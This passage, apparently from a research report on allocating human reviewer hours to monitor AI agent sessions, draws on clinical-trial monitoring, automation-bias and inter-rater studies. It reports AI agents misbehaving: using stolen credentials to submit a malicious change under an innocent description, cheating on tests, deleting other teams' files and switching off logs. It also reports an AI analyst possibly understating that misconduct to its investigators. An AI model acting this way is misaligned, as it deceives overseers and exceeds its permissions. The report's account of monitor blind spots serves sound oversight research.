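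The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, all the planted cases contained the same letter, and students became no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted cases drew people's eyes towards things that resembled the planted target but did not make them inspect more of the display. If a company plants only sessions in which an agent deletes data, its readers may get better at spotting deletions but not falsified experiments.

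Planted cases add a lot of work when each takes hours to read. In the two-letter experiments, Becker and colleagues added one for every three real cases. At that ratio, a team that examines 50 sessions a week would have to read about 17 more, which would take 44 hours at ADAMON's rate. The team would get an estimate of its recall as well as any improvement. Airports already use planted cases for both purposes. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, and officers who miss too many have to retrain.

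Telling readers the answer after every case can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report rare targets when they got this feedback, presumably because the answer was nearly always that no target was present. Feedback on planted cases works differently because it makes problems seem more common than they are.

Epping and colleagues used this in a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial image-labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned whether they had judged those correctly. Blast cells made up 20% of the other images throughout. When the researchers raised the share of blast cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer blast cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. That is often a good trade-off for an AI company, because a second person can check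 whatever the first one flags, but nobody rechecks what the first one passes.

The researchers also asked some participants how likely each image was to show a blast cell, and then corrected the answers with a formula:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the probability a person gives, q is the corrected probability, and α and β are the values that best fit the images with known answers. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, an answer of 30% becomes 56%, which changes a probable "no" to a probable "yes".

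When 20% of the known-answer images showed blast cells, groups of nine people who answered yes or no missed about 28% of the blast cells. When the researchers corrected each person's probabilities, averaged them across nine people and then corrected the average, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. This is the strongest result for any of these remedies, but each person had judged at least 200 images. A team that reads 50 sessions a week would need a long time to collect enough known answers to correct anyone's judgement reliably.

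Adding readers can increase misses if the majority decides. When each of three people has a 48.9% chance of recognising a blast cell, as in the students' experiment, the majority recognises it only 48.4% of the time. Misses also became more common in the actual data as groups grew from one student to seven.

A company can instead use two readers and follow up anything either of them reports. If each reader independently misses 51.1% of problems, both will miss the same problem only 26% of the time. Real readers tend to overlook the same things, so the gain would be smaller. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and one in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise recall above what double screening achieved, so a company that can't afford both has no clear reason to choose planted cases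 over a second reader to raise recall.

ADAMON's pairs worked together, which helps reviewers apply the manual consistently but doesn't show how often one would have missed what the other saw. Measuring that requires two people to read the same session separately before comparing their findings.

### Deference to the automated reviewer

People who read flagged sessions usually know what the automated reviewer concluded, and that can influence their judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

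| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings without misleading advice | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the "AI", and radiologists may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, gives some reason to think so. Nine of the studies it covers found this kind of deference, called automation bias, and four did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to take care.

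Effort also affects how often reviewers err. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. People examining agent actions may need only a minute to agree with the automated reviewer but hours to refute it.

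Deference can also make an automated reviewer look more accurate than it is. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 90 agent transcripts with the automatic labels in view. For 67 of them, the researcher confirmed all of a transcript's labels in one step. The automatic label for answer correctness agreed with the human verdict in 67 of 67 cases, all of them one-step confirmations. The paper says that this procedure favours agreement. A company that counts its readers' confirmations as evidence of precision may have the same problem.

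The simplest remedy is to have people record a judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification and then saw AI advice. One group wrongly switched to follow bad advice in 9.0% of cases, and the other in 3.9%. Both groups rejected good advice significantly more often than that.

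That second result suggests that a person who has already judged an agent's session harmless may refuse to change their mind when the automated reviewer has correctly found a problem. A company should therefore keep both judgements and send disagreements to someone else. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on transcripts.

Repeated false flags may push readers in the same direction. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop relying on an aid. When only 0.9% of flags are right, as in the middle row of the opening section's table, a reader who dismisses every flag without looking will be right more than 99% of the time. It is unknown how many false flags a transcript reader can go through before becoming careless. Mixing flagged sessions with random and planted ones, without telling readers which is which, should make automatic dismissal harder, but this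 also needs testing.

### What AI summaries leave out

Anthropic's readers start from summaries, and METR's investigation shows why companies use them and what can go wrong. The investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts and pick out passages for people to read. The investigators could not have covered so much material in six days without that help, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of it.

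Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The summaries could also understate the agents' misconduct. In one session, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, since the other agents had approved the change. Asking another copy of the same model was no substitute for a person's reading. The analysts' model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific case of it.

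A better summary would quote and link to the passages behind each claim, so that people could check it easily. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI but reduce it when the answer is easy to check. Quotations won't show what the summary omits, so people still need to read some transcripts, or long stretches of them, without a summary. No experiment seems to have compared people who read agent transcripts with and without summaries.

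### How often two readers agree

A judgement is hard to rely on if another competent reader would have reached a different one. The share of cases on which two people agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance when one answer is common. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

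In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people recruited online rated transcripts of conversations between agents. Two people rated each of 53 transcripts. These pairs agreed on 68% of yes-or-no questions about what had happened, with a kappa of 0.27. They agreed 76% of the time on whether an automated scorer's findings were correct, but kappa was only 0.14, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

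Experts also disagree about whether an analysis contains major errors. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training in statistics looked for such errors in 40 data analyses by AI agents. Three of them judged each analysis without knowing that an AI had produced it. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa that is less affected when one answer is much more common. With only one reviewer per analysis, the verdict would have depended heavily on who that reviewer was.

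An agent's compliance with policy may be especially hard to judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether the agent in each of 120 sessions did the task correctly, complied with policy, and made correct commitments. They agreed least about policy. Four automated evaluators judged compliance no better than a rule that called every session compliant, which matched the final human verdict an estimated 69% of the time.

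Part of the disagreement comes from vague questions. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, one question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automated scorer counted an offer made at any point, while people counted only offers made before the other agent rejected the proposal. Both readings are sensible, and one more sentence in the instructions would have made clear which to use.

ADAMON's consent checks show that reviewers can agree more often when the question is more precise. Monitors and auditors agreed on whether there was a consent problem in 73.3% of 1,402 cases. Most of the disagreements concerned the 298 problems that sites had apparently repaired before the audit. Excluding those problems, agreement was 93%. An examination manual for agents could replace "Did the agent comply with policy?" with questions such as "Who owned each file it deleted?" and "Where did the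 user give permission?"

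## Dividing a fixed number of reviewer hours

A team can't examine everything that might be worth examining, so it has to decide what to leave unread. Cragg and colleagues describe the same decision in clinical trials as judging the risk of not visiting a trial site now. An AI company can estimate the risk of not reviewing each class of agent session now and compare the classes.

### What an hour of reading is worth

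The loss that an hour of reading directly prevents is, on average:

value per hour = p × d × L × r / t

Here p is the chance that a session contains a problem, d is the chance that the reader notices it, and L is the loss if nobody acts on it. People can still prevent a share r of that loss when they read the session, and each reading takes t hours. L can be in any unit, because only the ratios between classes affect how to divide the hours.

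The invented company from earlier has agents that complete 1,000,000 sessions a week, 600 of which are flagged. Suppose the agents also request 300 irreversible changes a week, such as deleting a backup, and each request waits until a person decides. The company has 900 reviewer hours a week, the work of about 23 full-time people.

| Class | p | d | L | r | t | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
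| A: 300 requests for irreversible changes | 0.2% | 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 hour | 1.26 |
| B: 600 flagged sessions | 2% | 0.8 | 20 | 0.5 | half an hour | 0.32 |
| C: 999,400 routine unflagged sessions | 0.01% | 0.6 | 20 | 0.3 | half an hour | 0.00072 |

Examining everything in classes A and B takes 600 hours and prevents losses of 378 units in A and 96 in B. The remaining 300 hours are enough to examine 600 randomly chosen actions in class C, which directly prevents a loss of 0.2 units.

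An hour of review is worth most in class A partly because people examine the requests before anything happens. If they read the same requests the next day, when they could prevent perhaps 5% of the loss, an hour would be worth 0.07, less than in class B. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) supports including r in the formula. The paper ranked cases by how much a human reader's input was likely to improve the decision, but this ranking had no consistent advantage over simpler ones where the input could rarely change anything.

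In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula to choose which AI answers people should check. They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. When people could check only 144 answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both picked answers that were almost all wrong. However, only about 43 of the answers picked by risk could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those picked by the formula.

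The researchers constructed the errors and set by hand how easy each type was to correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real work. The formula also left more serious errors in place, because the worst types were hard to correct. An AI company could make the same mistake by skipping irreversible actions because r is low once they have happened. It should examine those actions beforehand, when r is high.

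Examining requests beforehand makes the hours harder to schedule. If requests arrive day and night, an average of 1.8 people will be busy with them at any moment, and the company needs more than that on duty to avoid long waits. Those people can read sessions from classes B and C between requests.

### Why each further hour is worth less

The values in the table are averages for each class. If people start with the sessions that look worst, later hours are worth less than earlier ones. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) ranked 26,710 AI judgments by their estimated risk of error. Checking the top 1% would have caught 14% of one type of error, the top 10% would have caught 59%, and the top 20% would have caught 75%. The first 1% would have caught more than eight times as many of these errors as an average 1% between the 10% and 20% marks. The ranking worked less well for another type of error.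 The top 1% contained only 4.5% of those errors, so the returns fell much more slowly.

Suppose the higher-scoring half of class B contains 8 of its 12 problems. An hour of review is then worth 0.43 in that half and 0.21 in the other.

The company could also have a second person examine each request in class A. If the second reader's mistakes were independent of the first reader's, this would catch another 21% of the problems and be worth 0.38 an hour. Readers tend to overlook the same things, though, so half of that, or 0.19, is a more reasonable guess. At that rate, a second reading of class A is worth slightly less than a first reading of the weaker flags.

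Tired readers also notice less, so d falls as the workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and less reliable with each one after that. Sending all 125 test actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This result depends on the assumed fatigue, and nobody has measured how quickly real reviewers of agent actions tire. The result is still a good reason to spread class A over many people.

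Ranking sessions by value per hour can also give the wrong choice when their lengths differ greatly. With ten hours left, a team could read one six-hour session that would save 7 units or two five-hour sessions that would save 5.5 each. The long session has the higher value per hour, but the two shorter ones save 11 units together. Park and colleagues note that finding the best choice is a knapsack problem. When readings take an hour or less and the budget is 900 hours, ranking by value per hour loses almost nothing.

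### Why routine sessions still get 300 hours

If the company followed the formula strictly, it would never read class C. The 300 hours spent on random readings could instead go to a second reading of class A, which would prevent a loss of about 57 units.

The company spends reviewer hours on random readings in class C because the p for that class is a guess that only random readings can check. If the guess of 0.01% is right, class C contains about 100 problems a week and an expected loss of 2,000 units, compared with 600 in class A and 240 in class B. Most of the loss is therefore in the class where an hour of reading prevents the least. The guess could also be far too low, since 600 random readings that find no problems can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would mean a loss of 100,000 units a week.

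Learning that p is 0.5% would change the division of reviewer hours only slightly, because an hour spent on class C would still be worth only 0.036. But it would show that the automated reviewer or the agents' permissions needed urgent work.

A single discovery can also be worth far more than the loss in that session. Readers have about a 3.5% chance of noticing a problem in class C in any week. If all 100 weekly problems had the same cause, and fixing it prevented ten more weeks of them, the fix would save 20,000 units. Averaged over all weeks, including those in which readers find nothing, that is about 2.4 units per hour of reading, more than class A. With ten equally common causes, the average would be 0.24 units per hour. Discoveries in class B can also lead to fixes, but a tenth example of a known problem adds little.

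Tax audits give some evidence of what is lost by reserving effort for random selection. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues used records of random US audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit.

| Selection rule | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimating underpayment across all taxpayers |
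|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mixture of targeted and random selection | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
| Random selection only | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

The mixture found 5% less money. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but individual estimates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 31%. Random audits are also more productive than random readings of agent sessions, since nearly half of the audits found at least $200 in underpaid tax.

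Insurers have a related problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers that investigate only suspicious claims can misjudge what fraud looks like, and it recommends adding some randomness to the selection.

### Cutting the budget to 600 hours

With 600 hours, the company can examine all of class A and has 300 hours left for the other two classes. Stopping the random readings would be the easiest cut, because it would reduce direct value by only 0.2 units and would not affect the review of classes A and B. However, the company would then learn nothing more about the class that contains most of its expected loss.

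The company should halve the random readings instead. With 300 a week, the upper limit after a clean week rises from 0.5% to 1%. Two clean weeks together bring it back to 0.5% if the agents haven't changed in the meantime, so the company mostly loses time.

The other 150 hours should come from the lower-scoring half of the flags, which reduces the loss prevented by 32 units. The company then spends 300 hours on class A and 150 each on classes B and C, and prevents a loss of 442 units instead of 474. Giving up a third of the hours reduces the direct value by only 7%.

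If the budget fell further, the company would have to choose between class A and the better half of the flags. On the averages in the first table, class B ranks above class A when p in class A is below about 0.05%, or one bad request in 2,000. The company's guess is only four times that, so it could easily be wrong about the order.

### How the rule compares with simpler ones

A company could also read only what the automated reviewer flags, concentrate on the most consequential actions, or give every class the same number of hours. For a fair comparison, suppose the company spends its spare hours sensibly under each rule. A company that follows flags lowers the flagging threshold and reads additional sessions, 0.5% of which have problems. A company that uses consequence tiers examines class A twice and spends any remaining hours reading a random sample of everything else.

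| Rule | Loss prevented with 900 hours | Loss prevented with 600 hours | Random readings with 900 hours | Random readings with 600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 144 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Consequence tiers only | 435 | 435 | 600 | 0 |
| Equal hours for each class | 474 | 327 | 600 | 400 |
| Mixed rule | 474 | 442 | 600 | 300 |

With 900 hours, equal shares do as well as the mixed rule because each of the three classes happens to need 300 hours. With 600 hours, equal shares leave 100 requests for irreversible changes unexamined.

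Consequence tiers come close to the mixed rule because class A accounts for most of the loss in the example. If L in class A were 100 instead of 1,000, 900 hours of review would prevent a loss of about 44 units under tiers and 134 under the mixed rule. Using flags alone does badly because nothing in the example makes dangerous requests more likely to be flagged. A very good automated reviewer would narrow the gap between flags alone and the other two rules.

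Experimental evidence supports considering both the likelihood and the consequence of failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compared ways of dividing a limited number of test runs among 70 scenarios for an airline-booking agent. They scored the impact of a failure from 1 for a lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. With only 50 runs, dividing them equally found 25% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice would have found. Choosing by failure rate alone found 67%, and choosing by impact times failure rate found 82%. The best method, which also predicted failures from the features of each task, found 86%.

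With 700 runs, even equal shares found 81%, so the choice of rule matters most when the budget is small. But the agent failed in about four runs in ten, which gave the adaptive methods many failures to learn from. They would have far fewer if failures occurred once in 10,000 runs.

### When the probabilities and losses are guesses

Critics can fairly object that multiplying several guesses gives a number that looks precise but means very little. Clinical trial staff have the same problem. In *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring*, Tudur Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2014) describe how a trials unit in Liverpool scores the hazards of each trial, and admit the scores can be subjective. The unit also looks separately at any hazard with a particularly high score, because a low average could hide it.

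An AI company can use ranges to find out which guesses matter.

| Class | Range for p | Range for L | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% to 0.5% | 200 to 5,000 | 0.06 to 16 |
| B | 1% to 3% | 10 to 40 | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| C | 0 to 0.5% | 10 to 40 | 0 to 0.07 |

Class C ranks below class B even with the guesses in the table most favourable to class C, so the company can justify reading class C only by what it learns from doing so. The ranges for classes A and B overlap, so either could rank higher. This doesn't matter with 900 hours, when people examine everything in both classes, but with 300 hours the company would have good reason to improve those estimates before dividing the hours.

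Rough guesses about a factor can still be better than leaving it out. Park and colleagues randomly changed their guesses about how easily people could correct each type of error. The full formula beat ranking by risk alone in every trial with changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in 94% of trials with changes of up to 0.2, and in 84% with changes of up to 0.3. Errors in the same direction were more harmful, and raising all the guesses by 0.2 made the formula do slightly worse than risk alone.

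For the rarest events, a company may have no useful data on p. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over about five months and rated none at its highest severity level. The Hugging Face break-in happened later and in a different setting, so that count was not necessarily wrong, but it would have been a poor basis for estimating the chance of such an event.

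### Mandatory classes and a cap on L

A catastrophic loss causes a worse problem for the formula. Suppose each request in class A has a one in ten million chance of starting a catastrophe with a loss of ten billion units. That raises the expected loss per request from 2 units to 1,002. The value of an hour rises from 1.26 to about 630, and a second reading is still worth about 95. Under the formula, people would examine class A again and again before they read a single flagged session. That decision would depend almost entirely on the probability and size of the catastrophe, and nobody can estimate either to within a factor of a hundred.

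A company can avoid this by making such actions a mandatory class. People examine every action in the class before it takes effect, regardless of the formula's result, and examine it twice if the company thinks that necessary. The company then uses the formula to divide the remaining hours, with L capped at, say, 1,000. It needs the mandatory class because a cap alone would rate catastrophes no worse than a deleted backup, and it needs the cap because one speculative number would otherwise still determine how it uses the remaining hours.

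Clinical trials have a similar rule for consent. Sites generally send the Liverpool unit a copy of every completed consent form within seven days, and the unit's staff go through each one with a checklist, even for trials with little added risk.

OpenAI's list of actions that Auto-review should block is a reasonable starting point for an AI company's mandatory classes. Amazon Web Services sorts agent actions more simply in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

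Mandatory classes have to stay small. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that a priority rating is useless when every risk is rated high. If requests in class A rose from 300 to 1,200 a week, they would need 1,200 hours, more than the whole budget. It would be tempting to spend only 15 minutes on each request, which would lower d by an unmeasured amount.

A better response to too much review work is to slow the agents down. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and risk level. When the work exceeds that maximum, the company should delay actions, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. AWS also recommends a time limit on each request, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on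 a safe default. For an irreversible change, the safe default is normally not to make it.

Mandatory classes can't cover a catastrophe that begins in an ordinary unflagged session. Random readings would almost certainly miss that session, so the company has to rely on limiting what agents can do in ordinary sessions. An agent may also do serious damage through many small steps, none of which belongs to a mandatory class.

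### Changing the allocation from week to week

The company should revise its estimates as readers report what they find. The share of readings that turn up a problem is an estimate of p × d, so the company doesn't need to know p and d separately.

The starting guesses for class A imply 1.4 discoveries per 1,000 requests. Suppose the company gives this estimate the same weight as 1,000 real examinations. If readers then examine 300 requests and find nothing, the estimate becomes 1.4 in 1,300 and the value falls from 1.26 to 0.97 an hour. If they find one problem, the estimate becomes 2.4 in 1,300 and the value rises to 1.66 an hour. Either way, class A stays well ahead of class B.

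A quiet week in class A is weak evidence of safety, since about two weeks in three would be quiet even if the original guess were right. After ten quiet weeks, the estimated value would drop just below class B's, but the data would still be compatible with a value of 0.90, nearly three times class B's. A company that automatically followed the estimate could then stop reviewing its most dangerous class, which is another reason to make reviewing that class mandatory.

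Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's adaptive method accounts for uncertainty by choosing scenarios partly at random. It draws a failure rate for each scenario from the range that the results so far make plausible, multiplies that rate by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few runs have wide ranges, so they sometimes have the highest product and get tested again. The researchers warn that a scenario with few runs and no failures is unexamined rather than verified safe.

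A discovery in class C should change the allocation much more than a quiet week does. Suppose a reviewer reading a random session finds that an agent switched off a log, and 2,000 other sessions that week used the same tool. The company can put those sessions in a new class and read 60 of them. If three show the same behaviour, an hour in the new class is worth 0.6, nearly twice as much as an hour in class B, and the new class should get more hours the following week.

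Setting some responses in advance stops people from explaining away each new result. In an example from the Liverpool unit's plan, staff contact a site when more than 5% of its participants lack data on the trial's main outcome, and visit if the next monitoring report shows that the problem persists. An AI company could also decide in advance to do 60 further readings after one confirmed case of an agent disabling a log, and to suspend the permission after a second case from another team.

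### When a fix is worth more than more reading

Reading a bad session afterwards recovers only part of the loss, and somebody has to do it again next week. Suppose six of the 12 problems in class B happen because agents can delete files in other teams' folders. These problems cause a loss of 120 units a week, and reading the flagged sessions prevents 48. If an engineer spends 40 hours removing the permission, the company saves the other 72 units every week. That is 1.8 units per hour of work in the first week alone, compared with 0.32 for reading class B. If the problem would otherwise have lasted ten weeks, the fix would save more than the same number of hours of reading even if it took over 2,000 hours.

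The right fix depends on the cause and does not always require a better reviewer. For example, the company should correct the task if agents cheat because a test is impossible to pass, and remove the permission if agents can change things they never need to change.

Improving the automated reviewer helps when false flags take up most of the readers' time or when random readings reveal a type of problem it misses. A filter that removed half the false flags in class B without losing any real ones would cut the reading from 300 hours to 153 and almost double the value of each hour. But a filter may remove real problems, as Anthropic's did with two mass deletions, so people have to keep reading a sample of what it discards.

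Making the automated reviewer catch more problems can give people more to read. If it caught ten of the 100 missed problems but also raised 600 new false flags, people would need 305 more hours to read them, at 0.26 an hour. That is a reasonable use of time if the company has the hours, but otherwise it adds to the backlog. Clinical trials offer little help in estimating what such improvements cost, because none of the 30 reports that Cragg and colleagues reviewed gave detailed costs for developing and maintaining central monitoring.

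More reading is better when nobody yet understands why the problems occur, or when each has a different cause. After a fix, people should also read some of the affected sessions to check that it worked. But extra reading hours will not help much if the company responds weakly to what its readers report, as some sponsors did in ADAMON.

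## What regulators and outside assessors ask for before accepting less human checking

A drug trial sponsor that checks less must be able to defend that choice, because regulators may inspect the trial and can refuse to approve the drug if they don't trust the data. Over three decades, regulators have gone from expecting monitors to visit trial sites to accepting some trials without any visits. They attach conditions, most of which an AI company could copy.

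### How the guideline came to allow trials without site visits

Regulators and drug industry associations agree on standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline on good clinical practice has had three main editions. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, quotes the original wording in *Oversight and monitoring activities* (2022), and the current wording appears in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

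| Edition | When a sponsor may rely on central monitoring alone |
|---|---|
| 1996, E6 | Only in "exceptional circumstances" |
| 2016, E6(R2) | Where the sponsor can justify it |
| 2025, E6(R3) | Central monitoring may reduce site visits "or be used on its own" |

Under the current edition, a sponsor must still explain its choice of monitoring methods in its monitoring plan. But monitors may now compare reported data with source records "on the basis of using samples". That is hard to reconcile with Hamidi and colleagues' view that cutting source data verification (SDV) without knowing what the reduced checking misses is contrary to good clinical practice.

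ICH's members endorsed E6(R3) in January 2025. It took effect in the EU that July, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in September. In July 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a version with a second annex. The annex covers topics such as using data from routine medical care, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The FDA and the EMA began encouraging risk-based monitoring in 2013, the FDA in a guidance document and the EMA in a reflection paper. They meant sponsors to look for less common problems too. The definition quoted in Duke University's workshop summary includes "risks that may be less likely to occur" but could significantly damage a trial.

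Both regulators changed their guidance before the best evidence existed. By 2013, researchers had compared verified and unverified data from the British cancer trial, but ADAMON's results came out in 2017, a year after E6(R2). The early case for change therefore probably rested on reasoning and on the experience of academic trials, which had long run with few visits. Only the 2025 edition of E6 came after ADAMON, TEMPER and START.

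The trial regulators' decision not to wait for an experiment doesn't show that an AI company can go without one of its own. The regulators were relaxing a practice with a long record, and they kept the power to inspect. No outside body has an equivalent power over how an AI company reviews its own agents.

### What a sponsor has to do in return

Most of the work comes before the trial starts. Under E6(R3), the sponsor identifies the factors critical to quality, which are those likely to meaningfully affect participants or the reliability of the results. It then judges each risk by how likely the harm is, how easy it would be to detect and how severe it would be. These are close to the quantities p, d and L in the previous section's formula, though the guideline doesn't call for multiplying them.

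Suppose a trial tests a blood thinner whose main danger is serious bleeding. The sponsor might treat consent, eligibility, doses, strokes and serious bleeds as critical, and decide that a mistyped height hardly matters. An unreported bleed is dangerous and hard to notice from the trial's office, so the monitoring plan might include reading the medical records of some participants at every site.

The sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance where relevant. In this trial, it might accept that up to 3% of participants miss their final assessment. If 6% miss it, staff have to check for a common cause, such as a clinic that closes too early, and decide whether to act. The sponsor then has to describe the breach and its response in the trial's final report, so it can't quietly move the limit.

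If a sample reveals poor data, the sponsor may need to check a larger one. The MHRA suggests monitoring a site heavily at first and easing off once it proves reliable, with closer attention to sites the sponsor has not worked with before. A newly deployed AI model resembles an unfamiliar site, so the previous model's good record is weak grounds for reviewing fewer of the new one's actions.

The sponsor remains responsible for the trial even if it hires a contractor to run it. It has to oversee the contractor's work and decide what to do about serious findings. By the same logic, a company that uses an AI model to do its reviewing would still be responsible for whatever the model misses.

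A company can use the right tools and still not meet these conditions. At the Duke workshop, the FDA said that remote monitoring alone does not make a trial's oversight risk-based, and that some companies believed they had adopted risk-based oversight when the FDA thought they had not. An AI company could make the same mistake by running an automated reviewer on every session without first deciding which failures matter most.

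### How inspectors treat data that nobody verified

In the United States, E6(R3) is guidance rather than law. The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes it as "not binding on FDA or the public" and allows other approaches that satisfy the relevant statutes and regulations. In the UK, sponsors must follow the legislation and the principles of good clinical practice, but the legislation does not require regular site visits.

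The MHRA also does not approve monitoring plans in advance. The sponsor writes the plan, follows it and keeps the evidence, and inspectors may examine all of this later. "Acceptance" in clinical trials therefore means that the sponsor takes a documented risk, and an inspector may later disagree with that decision.

According to *Oversight and monitoring activities*, inspectors expect to find some discrepancies in data that the sponsor never planned to verify. They are much more concerned by errors in critical data that a monitor has recorded as verified. This is sensible because it doesn't punish a sponsor for being open about what it leaves unchecked. An outside assessor of an AI company could similarly be more concerned about a dangerous session that a person read and passed than about one that nobody read.

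Like sponsors, MHRA inspectors choose what to examine according to risk, so they are unlikely to look at the data a sponsor left unverified. If the risk assessment is wrong, both will probably miss the problem. Outside assessors of AI companies should therefore examine a random sample of the sessions the company considers safe.

The MHRA also reports that in many inspections, monitors had found a problem at a site but nobody had dealt with it properly or in time. An assessor who checks only how well a company detects problems would miss these failures.

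### Why sponsors were slow to check less

Clinical trials were slow to adopt risk-based monitoring after the FDA permitted it. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Barnes, Stansbury and colleagues, 2021) reports data on 6,513 trials that seven contract research companies were running for sponsors at the end of 2019. Six years after the FDA's guidance, only 22% of these trials used at least one of the five components of risk-based monitoring. Central monitoring was the most common, at 19%. Only 15% of the trials had reduced source data verification (SDV), and 8% had reduced source data review (SDR).

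These figures and the survey in which 17 of 18 large drug companies no longer required 100% SDV can both be right, because a company may drop the requirement but still verify everything in most of its trials. Many trials running in 2019 had also started years earlier, under older plans.

According to Barnes and colleagues, some sponsors wrongly assumed that regulators would be less likely to accept the data. Others found the methods unfamiliar and complicated. When auditors found trivial discrepancies at a site, staff sometimes went back to verifying more. Sponsors were especially reluctant to read fewer medical records because they feared missing adverse events, a fear that seems reasonable given ADAMON's count of unreported events.

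Checking less did not always save work. In a 2016 survey described in the Duke summary, trial sites reported more work and higher costs under risk-based monitoring, with no change in data quality or participants' safety. One contract research company found that it could not save money by adding new tools to its old procedures. Workshop participants used the term "Christmas tree" for a plan that keeps adding checks without removing old ones.

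The pandemic then forced sponsors to change. At one contract research company, the share of monitoring visits done remotely rose from 18% in February 2020 to 93% in April. Monitoring detected about as many protocol breaches unrelated to COVID-19 as before. Barnes and colleagues take this as a sign that it had lost little or none of its effectiveness, but a count of detected breaches can't show how many went undetected. Their group represents companies that sell monitoring services, including remote ones, so it had an interest in the result. The 22% is best read as a pre-pandemic baseline, and the share today is probably higher.

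### What GovAI wants AI companies to report

AI companies have no equivalent of E6(R3) for reviewing their own agents. The closest thing to a reporting standard is a set of five recommendations from GovAI, four of which involve reporting figures.

| What the company would report | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The share of model output that the automated reviewer reads, for each type of use | Where an agent could act without any review |
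| The share of planted test cases that the whole process sends to a person | How many problems the reviewer and later filters lose |
| The share of those cases that the person escalates | How often readers recognise what they are looking at |
| The time between an attack and its detection | Whether anyone could still have limited the damage |

GovAI's fifth recommendation is that the planted cases should resemble what a misaligned model might really do.

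The companies should also report how many cases they planted, because a percentage alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If all 29 planted cases reach a person, the company can say with 95% confidence that more than 90% of such cases would. To say the same about 99%, it would need to plant 299 cases and have all of them reach a person.

GovAI's list covers detection well, but it is narrower than what trial regulators expect. It leaves out what the company considers an unacceptable result and what the company does when it gets one. It also relies on planted attacks and includes no random checks of unflagged sessions.

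### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies them to the most advanced AI models, on the grounds that in some uses their failure could kill people or cause significant property damage.

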